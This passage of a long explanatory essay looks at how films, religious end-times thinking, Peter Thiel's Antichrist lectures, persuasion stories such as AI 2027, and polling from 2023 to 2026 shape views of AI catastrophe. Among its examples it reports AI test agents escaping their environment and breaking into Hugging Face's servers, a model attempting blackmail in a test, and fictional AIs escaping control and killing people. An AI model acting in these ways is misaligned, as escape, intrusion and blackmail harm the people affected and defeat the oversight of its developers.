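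Reminding people of a film is a weaker treatment than showing it to them, and nearly everyone in the sample had grown up in a country where jokes about The Terminator were common. So although the experiment can rule out a large effect from mentioning the films in a policy debate, it cannot show what Americans would think of autonomous weapons if the films had never been made.

### Terminators at the Pentagon and in Geneva

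Military officials have used the Terminator to explain what worries them. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" (Reynolds 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), meaning the problem of a machine that can kill people and uses AI to decide what to do. He asked how anyone would know what was in its mind, and what America's adversaries would do with the technology. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, wondered how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that could make decisions faster than people, even if the decisions were bad.

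Both men used the same film, but Selva's question was a reason for caution, while Work's could justify building faster weapons. Reynolds worries about the second use because talk of rivals with Terminators may encourage an arms race and draw attention away from duller systems that already help to choose targets.

These remarks show that the officials expected their listeners to know the film, but not that it changed a decision. The Defense Department had issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012, four years before Selva named the conundrum. For *WarGames*, there is at least an account of the question it led President Reagan to ask.

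Another general, John Shanahan, complained that science fiction made AI seem unreal. He told Congress that AI is "science fiction" to people in the military until they try it and see it working. He was talking about everyday military uses, not a catastrophe, but his complaint resembles that of AI safety researchers who think *The Terminator* makes their warnings sound absurd.

Supporters of stricter controls have had similar trouble. *The ‘Black Mirror’ spectre and autonomous weapons*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, reports that people often use the Terminator scenario to dismiss questions about how much control humans will keep over new weapons. The group therefore considers the film useless to its side. The group gives no count of how often this happens, and Young and Carpenter's results suggest that the comparison makes little difference to the wider public.

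In 2014 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published an article on its website praising the messages of a new *RoboCop* film. But Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, found that journalists and independent bloggers made most of the comparisons with science fiction. Carpenter also noticed that jokes about science fiction could make an argument less tense and make people who disagreed about weapons feel they belonged to the same group of nerds. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on interviews with leading campaigners and attendance at their events. This method can show how people use stories in a negotiation, but not how the negotiation would have gone without the stories.

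In November 2017, during a United Nations meeting on weapons in Geneva, campaigners first screened *Slaughterbots*, a film Stuart Russell produced with the Future of Life Institute to show to diplomats. In the film, a salesman demonstrates a drone, small enough to sit in his hand, that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then start using the drones. At the end Russell appears as himself and says that the technology already exists in separate pieces.

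The film lacks several features that make *The Terminator* easy to dismiss. It is set in the near future, nobody travels through time, and the machines do what people tell them. But Paul Scharre, a former soldier who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 policy, called it sensationalist in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He argued that defences against small drones would be available and that governments had little reason to mass-produce weapons that terrorists could use in the way the film shows. Russell and several colleagues replied that he was too confident about the defences.

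Scharre wondered in his book whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the passage and asserts that science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers realise. Young and Carpenter's experiment gives some reason to doubt this claim, at least for people who are not devoted fans.

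Millions of people watched *Slaughterbots* online, but the number of views doesn't show whether it changed minds. The lack of a treaty from the talks in Geneva by the end of 2025 is also weak evidence of how persuasive the film was, because several military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed a binding ban more to keep useful weapons than because of any film.

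## Religious end times and AI catastrophe compared since 2008

Some scholars trace hopes and fears about advanced AI to the Bible rather than to Hollywood. They think people who expect a superhuman machine to transform or destroy the world have much in common with people who expect the Rapture. Those who consider the risk of AI catastrophe imaginary like the comparison, because calling a forecast a religion is a quick way to dismiss it. The scholars mostly made narrower claims, and one of the best known studied people who were looking forward to superhuman machines.

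### An apocalypse without God

Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will end, that a perfect one will replace it, and that a redeemer will cast down the wicked and raise up the righteous. Hughes, who directs a think tank on emerging technologies, found this expectation in many cultures, including among Chinese peasants who followed rebels claiming to be the coming Buddha. He also counted revolutionary socialism and fascism as millennial, though they appealed to science or the nation instead of prophecy. By that standard, a movement doesn't need to believe in God to be millennial, so one concerned with computers could qualify.

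In *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases*, a talk at Oxford in July 2008, Hughes named four errors that millennialist thinking encourages: over-optimism, over-pessimism, fatalism and messianism. An over-optimist might ignore the risks of AI and assume it will cure every disease. A fatalist thinks nobody can change the outcome, and a messianic group thinks only its own members can save everyone. Hughes wanted people to recognise these habits of mind so that they could judge catastrophic risks without them, and he did not conclude that the risks were unreal.

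*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), later expanded into a book, is a study of religious ideas in popular science writing about robots and AI. Early Jewish and Christian believers in the apocalypse felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci, a scholar of religion, found the same three features in writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. These writers were frustrated with the human body and looked forward to a paradise of intelligent machines, which people could join by copying their minds into computers.

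Geraci argued in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that people hold these beliefs because Jewish and Christian ideas about the apocalypse pervade Western culture. A resemblance between the two sets of ideas isn't enough to show that one caused the other. People everywhere dislike illness and death, so someone who had never heard of Revelation could also hope that a machine would end both.

About 60 people attended one transhumanist conference at a British university in the 2010s. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. One speaker hoped to end suffering altogether, partly by altering people to be happier from birth. When the audience brought up Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content, he answered that Huxley's society was stagnant and his own would be a utopia. Others talked about descendants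 who would live among the stars and might not be recognisably human, and described the Earth as disposable. These views closely fit Geraci's description.

*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Beth Singler and Fraser Watts, compares AI research with waiting for the Second Coming. It calls the research a "millenarian project" because its ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future. Singler is an anthropologist who has done fieldwork among transhumanists and people who fear AI. The comparison was stronger when AI could do only narrow tasks. AI systems have since become far more capable, whereas groups that wait for Christ have no partial results to show.

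*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extended the argument from hope to fear. In many religious stories, a time of upheaval has to come before a new Eden, and Thelot finds the same sequence in stories about AI. Thelot describes "AI doomers", people who expect AI to destroy humanity, as joining an old conversation about the end times.

### How well the comparison fits

Kurzweil fits this description much better than Yudkowsky does. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines and escape death, while Yudkowsky expects machines to kill everyone. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) similarly contrasts Christian millenarians, who expected Christ to turn the world into a permanent utopia, with people who fear that technology will destroy it. The essay nevertheless calls the psychological effects on both groups "remarkably similar".

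Many people who fear AI also believe that a safe version could end disease and poverty. The distinction is less sharp for them, because they think the future could be something like heaven or hell, depending on what people do in the next few years.

The argument for AI risk also has steps that an outsider can check. Critics can dispute, and engineers can test, whether a real system would resist being switched off, as Russell's coffee robot would. Nobody can test the claim in *Left Behind* that Jesus will kill the Antichrist's soldiers by speaking, and dispensationalists who disagree about the end times argue over what Bible verses mean.

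People who warn about AI often state a probability, such as 10%, which few preachers do for the Rapture. In doing so, they make their forecast clearer and admit they might be wrong, but they don't necessarily make it more scientific. Nobody can derive the number from past cases, because there are none, and if no catastrophe happens, a person who said 10% can point out that they gave that outcome a 90% chance.

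Perhaps the most obvious difference is that AI safety researchers want to prevent the catastrophe, while LaHaye's heroes never try to stop a plague. This difference doesn't hold for prophecy in general. Rayner points out in *Culture and the Credibility of Catastrophe* that prophets of doom have often demanded that people reform to avert the disaster. In the Book of Jonah, the people of Nineveh repent and God spares the city. Rayner thought that modern fears of catastrophe keep such traditional features even though people present them as scientific.

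Some people who fear AI have also behaved much as the comparison would predict. In 2010 a member of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, suggested that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it. Anyone who had never heard of the idea would be safe. This resembles the doctrine that people who hear the message and reject it are damned. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years, although he later said he had never thought the argument worked. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the member's username, and some readers found it distressing.

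On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that his institute would now aim to help humanity "die with dignity", because he thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI. His pessimism seemed sincere, although the date let readers take the announcement as a joke. If he was wrong about the odds, his view was what Hughes called over-pessimism. He still urged people to improve the odds, however slightly, so it wasn't quite fatalism.

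These are striking cases, but they involve one forum and its founder. Isbrücker (2024), in *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, warns that concentrating on the extreme utopian or dystopian outcomes of AI may obscure larger facts about it. Scholars who concentrate on the most apocalyptic speakers could be making a similar mistake. Popular science writers have good reason to promise a great deal, and anthropologists are unlikely to study an engineer who puts the risk at 2% and treats the work as an ordinary job.

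### Why a resemblance to religion cannot refute a forecast

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay written for the effective altruism community, compares claims about the end of the world made by evangelicals, climate scientists and AI researchers. It argues that an implicit religious story leads Toby Ord to overstate the danger from AI relative to climate change. That could be true, but to show it, a critic would have to find the error in Ord's reasoning, because an accurate warning could sound religious too. If AI really could kill everyone, the first people to notice would be few, talk about the end of history, and sound urgent.

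The resemblance between AI warnings and religious end times can make the warnings weaker evidence of danger. Suppose someone who has heard nothing about AI risk puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, then learns that a group of clever people is warning of one. If such a group would appear 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the estimate should rise to 25%. But if people are so fond of apocalyptic stories that such a group would appear 80% of the time even without any danger, the estimate should rise only to about 11%. That fondness removes nearly all of the warning's value as evidence, but it doesn't justify an estimate below the original 10%. Any technical argument the group offers still has to be judged separately.

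Nuclear weapons show the danger of dismissing a threat because people associate it with religious prophecy. The film of *The Late Great Planet Earth* matched warheads to scripture, and millions of Americans read about nuclear war as the fulfilment of prophecy, but the missiles in the silos were real.

The comparison is more useful as a warning about how groups treat their mistakes. William Miller, a Baptist preacher in New York State, convinced many thousands of people that Christ would return by 1844. When the last date, 22 October, passed uneventfully, some of his followers decided that the date had been right and the event had taken place in heaven. AI researchers have also made predictions that failed. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

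A forecaster can change a date without behaving like Miller's followers, just as weather forecasters revise their predictions every few hours. The comparison depends on whether a missed date makes forecasters less confident in the method that produced it, and whether they said beforehand what would count as being wrong. The same test applies to someone who is certain that AI will turn out well, since Hughes's list also includes over-optimism.

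### What beliefs about the end of the world predict

The scholars who made the comparison mostly interpreted texts and small groups. Psychologists have since measured how ordinary people's beliefs about the end of the world relate to their views of particular dangers. For *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), Billet, White and colleagues first ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada to develop a questionnaire. It measures how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural force will, how much influence they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad.

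In the main study, from mid-2025, 1,409 Americans filled in the questionnaire. They were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. People rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme responses. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) lists these as spending 10% of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

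Felton reports that 28.9% of respondents agreed the world would end in their lifetime. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) says this matches national polls in which 29% to 39% of Americans thought they were living in the end times. However, the study and the polls asked different questions. In Pew's 2022 survey, far more people said they were living in the end times than expected Jesus to return in their lifetime. The psychologists also recruited people by religion, so their sample did not represent the country as a whole.

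The table below gives the main results described in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* and Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026). The last two columns are guesses about how two kinds of believer would answer, based on what each group says about the end.

| Belief about the end | People who held it more strongly | Someone who accepts the *Left Behind* timetable | Someone who expects an AI catastrophe |
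|---|---|---|---|
| It is near | Saw risks as more severe and supported extreme action more | Agrees | Often agrees |
| Humans will cause it | Saw risks as more severe | Mostly disagrees | Agrees |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Supported extreme action less | Agrees | Disagrees |
| I can influence it | Supported extreme action more | Mostly disagrees | Varies |
| It will be a good thing | Tolerated more risk and supported extreme action more | Agrees | Disagrees |

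If these guesses are right, the two believers share little beyond the sense that time is short. They differ on the cause, and beliefs about the cause separated people who wanted to act from people who didn't. A theory that treats fear of AI as a modern version of belief in the Rapture would miss this difference. The results also complicate Barker and Bearce's argument that people who expect the end care less about the future, because those who thought the end was near were more willing to support drastic measures.

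The finding about people who welcome the end puzzled the researchers, since someone who looks forward to the apocalypse has little reason to prevent it. The three extreme responses may partly explain the finding. A person who hopes for a new world might support overthrowing the government for reasons unrelated to pandemics or AI, and someone reluctant to impose martial law does not necessarily oppose ordinary safety rules. The researchers checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking explained the result, and neither did.

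According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. These figures are respectable for a survey, but using the beliefs to predict each person's severity rating would reduce the typical error by only about 8%. StudyFinds contrasts the 15% with under 6% for political conservatism. The lower figure is the share of variation in end-of-world beliefs that conservatism explained, so the comparison doesn't show that these beliefs matter more than politics in judging risk.

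The evidence on AI specifically is limited. The survey's technological category combined AI with disinformation. With five categories, only about 280 people would have answered questions about this one, or fewer than 50 from each religious group. Matthew Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime see AI, among other risks, as more severe. The survey supports his claim for global risks in general. A larger survey would be needed to show whether evangelicals, for example, fear an AI catastrophe more or less than people without a religion.

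Because the study was a single survey, anxiety could explain the links. An anxious person might expect both an early apocalypse and a bad pandemic. The links remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

The number of people these links affect will depend partly on religious change. Torres (2017) cites Pew's projection that 87% of the world's population will belong to a religion by 2050, and expects this to influence how countries deal with existential risks. If Billet's results hold elsewhere, the direction of that influence depends on what the religions teach about the end of the world. A growing church whose members think humans are ruining the world would respond differently from one whose members think God has already chosen the day. The psychologists studied only North Americans,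 and none from Hindu or Buddhist traditions, in which many people think of time as a cycle.

### AI in biblical prophecy

Some believers connect AI with the apocalypse on their own. In *Left Behind*, the speaking image of the beast is a statue, but readers in 2026 have talking machines on their phones. The mark of the beast is also easy to imagine as an AI system that approves or blocks payments.

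In these readings the machine obeys the Antichrist. Someone who accepts them could therefore be terrified of AI without worrying that it might escape human control, and would take no comfort in research that made it more obedient. Such beliefs can affect behaviour. Billet points out, in UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, that fear of accepting the mark of the beast discouraged some people from being vaccinated against COVID-19. Hughes noticed a similar reaction to technologies that would enhance the human body, which apocalyptic Christians and some secular people who expect catastrophe had begun to include in their accounts of the end times. He feared that violence was becoming more likely because every side was convinced that humanity's fate was at stake.

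### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook and co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025 in which he described an Antichrist who comes to power by promising to protect people from technology. This reverses the usual prophecy about technology. The Times (2025) reported that the organisers revoked one listener's ticket after he posted a summary online. According to The Week's *Religion*, *The Washington Post* obtained leaked recordings the following month and reported that Thiel had called critics of technology and AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

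Thiel's argument has an economic part and a religious part. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the economic part. Without growth, people fight over a fixed supply of resources, and AI is the only technology likely to produce much growth soon, so people should accept more risk from AI than they otherwise would. The religious part is that people frightened of nuclear war, climate change or AI may accept a world government that promises to keep them safe, and that such a government could become a tyranny nobody could escape.

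Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes how Thiel developed this in two essays for the religious journal *First Things*. Thiel thinks the Antichrist might have looked like a mad scientist in earlier centuries but would now be a kindly administrator who talks about safety and ethics. He and his co-author, Sam Wolfe, take this portrait from a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, whose Antichrist is a humanitarian who brings peace and wins the world's affection, then its obedience. Thiel sees climate activists such as Greta Thunberg and AI safety researchers such as Yudkowsky as the Antichrist's unwitting helpers, because they ask for the treaties and global rules he would need. Yudkowsky has also been accused of inventing a false apocalypse.

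A person can worry about the political danger without accepting the theology. Governments use fear to gain power, and many people who want limits on AI also fear a state that uses it to watch and control everyone. But Thiel's argument offers no way to compare the risk of tyranny with the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a treaty cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points and raised the chance of a lasting world tyranny by half a point. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the treaty would be worth having, but reversing the numbers would reverse that conclusion. A reader who already believes that the treaty serves the Antichrist has no reason to estimate these probabilities. Governments have also signed treaties restricting nuclear and chemical weapons without creating a world government.

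Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Palantir sells surveillance software, and Thiel has backed dozens of AI companies. These interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't refute it, just as a resemblance to Revelation doesn't refute Yudkowsky's. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that if regulators are legionnaires of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation is well designed.

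Theologians were mostly unimpressed. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern* relays an Austrian magazine's report that Catholic theologians at the University of Innsbruck found Thiel's thesis "problematic" and "unsatisfactory". The newsletter is openly hostile to Thiel and may have picked the harshest remarks. When Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the pope on AI, responded with an essay and asked in its title whether Thiel should be burned at the stake, according to The Monastery's *Why Some Catholics Want Peter Thiel Burned at the Stake*.

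Thiel says the Antichrist interests him mostly because nobody else is talking about the subject. Seen & Unseen's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, a Christian commentary, says the obsession is not new. It quotes a New Testament passage from around the end of the first century, which says the spirit of the Antichrist is "already in the world". Christians have since identified many rulers and popes as the Antichrist, but the end of history did not follow in any of these cases.

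The ending of Solovyov's story also supports Thiel's argument less than the beginning does. The Antichrist offers Catholics, Orthodox and Protestants what each has always wanted, and most of them accept. Then Elder John, an Orthodox leader, asks the Antichrist what he himself believes about Christ, and he can't answer. His silence about Jesus exposes him, but a politician who signed an AI treaty could easily answer the same question.

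Pope Leo XIV has been open to regulating AI, while Thiel draws on the same scriptures to oppose restraints on it. By July 2026, Thiel had reportedly cast the pope, too, as unwittingly helping the Antichrist. Thiel's argument may appeal more to American evangelicals, who already support international climate policies less than other Americans do, but nobody seems to have asked them about it.

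## Company warnings, real incidents and public opinion from 2023 to 2026

Until 2023, most of the people who said publicly that AI could wipe out humanity were philosophers, AI safety researchers and bloggers, and it was easy to suppose they had watched too much science fiction. That became harder on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible.

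The statement didn't explain how extinction would happen, so readers who wanted to picture it had to supply their own story, and many already had one from films. The signatures also raised a new doubt, because a company that warns about its own product may be admitting something against its interests or advertising how powerful the product is.

### President Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share their safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported for the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed told the reporters that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

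News coverage soon gave the film a larger role. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity, the film's rogue AI, "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club went further with its headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*.

The A.V. Club's version can't be right, because Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco to discuss AI in June 2023, before *Dead Reckoning* reached cinemas that July, and told them to take as long as they needed. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings with scientists, company heads and the cabinet. Biden saw fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Boak and O'Brien trace his interest in labelling AI-generated material to fakes like these.

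Reed's remark is one aide's impression, and it implies that Biden was already worried before he saw the film. It is weaker evidence than Kaplan's account of Reagan and *WarGames*, in which the film prompted Reagan to ask a specific question. Nobody seems to have identified any part of Biden's order that came from *Dead Reckoning*, though the film may have added slightly to his worry. His successor, Donald Trump, revoked the order in January 2025.

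### Stories written to persuade

Some of the people who warn about AI now write the stories themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes the near future almost month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. China steals one of them, and a later system, Agent-4, turns out to be pursuing its own goals. A committee must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

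The story has two endings. In one, the company carries on because it fears losing to China, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down and builds systems it can understand. Humanity survives, but a few people end up with enormous power.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put a story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). In the story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it and releases a virus that gives people cancer. Humanity comes to depend on Sable for treatments and gives it more and more computing power, until it no longer needs people.

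In 2007 Yudkowsky had complained that a storyteller has to choose one weapon and one ending. He and Soares now chose one of each, but told readers that the real events would be different. They compare the situation to playing a far stronger chess program, where anyone can predict that the program will win but not which moves it will make. The comparison holds only if the AI is far more capable than people and acts against them, and critics dispute both.

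Tversky and Kahneman's theory suggests a reason to write a detailed story anyway. Someone who can imagine only armed robots will struggle to take other catastrophes seriously, and in both of these stories the machines use disease to win. Writing out the steps also gives critics more specific claims to challenge than the one-sentence statement of 2023 did. A biologist, for example, can argue that Sable's virus is impossible.

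But the detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is, as with Linda the bank teller, and absorbed readers may question it less. Both effects can make the story more persuasive without helping readers judge how likely it is.

Putting a year in the title adds another risk, which is that readers may dismiss the whole danger as invented if that year passes safely. Kokotajlo's team presented 2027 as a plausible date for the most dramatic events, and some of them thought a later one more likely, but many readers will remember only the title. Dismissing the danger would be an overreaction. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe will ever happen, including a 10% chance that it happens by the end of 2027. If 2028 arrives without one, catastrophe still accounts for 20 of the remaining 90 percentage points, so the reader's estimate should fall to about 22%.

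Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. The administration has since treated faster AI development as a priority, so if the story alarmed him, that had little visible effect on policy.

No published experiment seems to have compared people who read *AI 2027* or the Sable story with people who read the same argument without a plot. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern in Hoes and Gilardi's study, but a headline has no characters and takes seconds to read.

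### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. An Associated Press article that WTOP carried began by saying James Cameron "did warn us". It called "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July 2026, though it quoted nobody using the name. Logan Graham, who leads a testing team at Anthropic, told his colleagues to remember the moment as the first true AI safety incident. Others drew the more practical lesson that companies needed better defences.

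Cameron had already claimed credit for a warning in a 2023 interview with the Canadian broadcaster CTV, saying that he had warned people in 1984 and they hadn't listened. The Associated Press doubted that he had meant *The Terminator* as a warning, and repeated the legend that the idea came to him in a fever dream. Anyone who treats the film as a forecast should also count its failed prediction that Skynet would attack in 1997.

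Cameron's main worry in 2023 was also different from what happened at Hugging Face. He told CTV that the biggest danger was AI in weapons, because it would leave people unable to de-escalate. In a 2024 video he said that "the Skynet problem" was "an actual thing". The agents at Hugging Face had no weapons, and nobody had put them in charge of anything comparably dangerous.

The Entity in the *Mission: Impossible* films, which spreads from one computer network to another, resembles OpenAI's agents more than Skynet does. Skynet never escapes from a test, because the military gives it control. However, far fewer people would have understood "Entity Day". If people use the first example that comes to mind, a journalist looking for a name would choose Skynet even though it fits less well.

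Like Reason's review of the series, the article's summary of *Terminator 2* left out the operators' attempt to switch Skynet off, the part of the plot closest to the technical argument.

The Associated Press also quoted a Reddit user who had said "Skynet is Here" about Lavender, an Israeli military system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The military says its analysts check the results independently. Calling both Lavender and OpenAI's agents Skynet hides the fact that Lavender did what the military built it to do, while the agents did something their developers had not intended. People might want stricter rules for armies if Lavender alarmed them, or for AI companies if the agents did.

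### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Several organisations polled Americans about AI in September 2026, as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. In that poll, 17% said advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounded the combined 63% up to two-thirds.

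Public First put the same question to more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to the Ukrainian news site IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries, including the United States, saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12% thought humanity's destruction was almost certain, so Americans were more likely than most to choose the most extreme answer.

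It is hard to know how literally to take that answer. Few people treat AI as the most important issue in politics, although someone who was almost certain that it would kill everyone might be expected to. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

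A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. About 2% thought it likely and did name AI, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% named AI, and with rounding the two figures could be the same. Expecting AI to end humanity therefore seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters treated AI as a political priority.

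Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The combined 73% is higher than Politico's 63%, but the questions differ. A person can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

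Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because many people worry about both and Quinnipiac made them choose. But if *The Terminator* dominated how Americans think about AI, far more people should have chosen autonomous agents than humans, especially two months after the events that the Associated Press called "Skynet Day".

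The questions about AI in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears are about politics and the economy, so the survey can't show how many people fear a machine uprising.

In the Politico poll, about half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone believed their own warnings, while 26% thought that the leaders were marketing their products. About a quarter of Americans thus had a reason to dismiss the warnings that was unrelated to science fiction.

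### The same question since 2023

Polls with different wording cannot show whether worry has risen. In August 2023, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey of registered voters in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. That survey and Politico's measured different things, so Politico's lower figure of 63% does not show that concern fell over three years.

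A better guide is a question YouGov has repeated since 2023. On 3 April that year, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Later samples were smaller, with 1,989 adults that November and 1,110 at the end of 2024, when the trade site MarketingProfs reported the result.

| When asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Reported by |
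|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | YouGov |
| Earlier in 2024 | 39% | YouGov |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |

Concern fell by ten points in the twenty months after April 2023, then rose most of the way back by the following summer. The fall is too large for chance to explain, since a sample of about 1,100 has a margin of error of roughly three points. The company heads' statement on extinction came out between the first two polls, and concern had not risen by the second.

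By 2026, concern about AI ending humanity differed by political leaning. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that YouGov's question is ambiguous. People might answer according to how probable they think extinction is or simply how terrible it would be. Since the wording stayed the same, this matters less for the trend than for the level of concern. YouGov also found in April 2023 that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did.

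### Whether films can explain the change

The Terminator films did not change between April 2023 and December 2024, so they cannot by themselves explain why concern fell and then rose again. Films about AI in general do not explain it either, because Maynard's count suggests they had been getting less dystopian over the decades, which would predict a slow decline in worry.

New films might matter more, but looking at a single release can be misleading, because concern moved in opposite directions around two of them. *Dead Reckoning* came out between YouGov's first two polls, when concern fell from 46% to 43%. Its sequel, *The Final Reckoning*, came out in May 2025, between the March and June polls, when concern rose from 37% to 43%.

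That would require an implausibly persuasive film. If one adult in ten had seen it by June, it would have had to change the minds of 60% of them to raise national concern by six points. Even the whole gap in concern that Leiserowitz found between people who had and had not seen *The Day After Tomorrow* was only 11 points. *AI 2027* also appeared that spring, as did news reports that an Anthropic model had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test.

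Politics is a likelier explanation than films for the growing gap over AI between liberals and conservatives, who grew up with the same *Terminator*. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, a higher share than among Republicans. Trump then took office and dismissed warnings about existential risk while promoting AI as a national priority. In a survey on 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). People may be judging AI partly by what they think of the president.

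Worry about jobs probably affects public opinion of AI too. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that, in Pew polling, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among people under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. People in this age group were born after *The Terminator* came out, and many were looking for their first job.

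A survey by Bentley University and Gallup found that attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. According to Semafor, nearly four in ten adults surveyed thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. In YouGov's polling, people also became more relaxed about AI before they became more worried, though the timing was different.

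Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to remove worry about it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, as were 50% of all Americans. In YouGov's poll at the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. People can overrate their own knowledge, but these results don't fit well with the idea that the fear comes mainly from people who know AI only from films.

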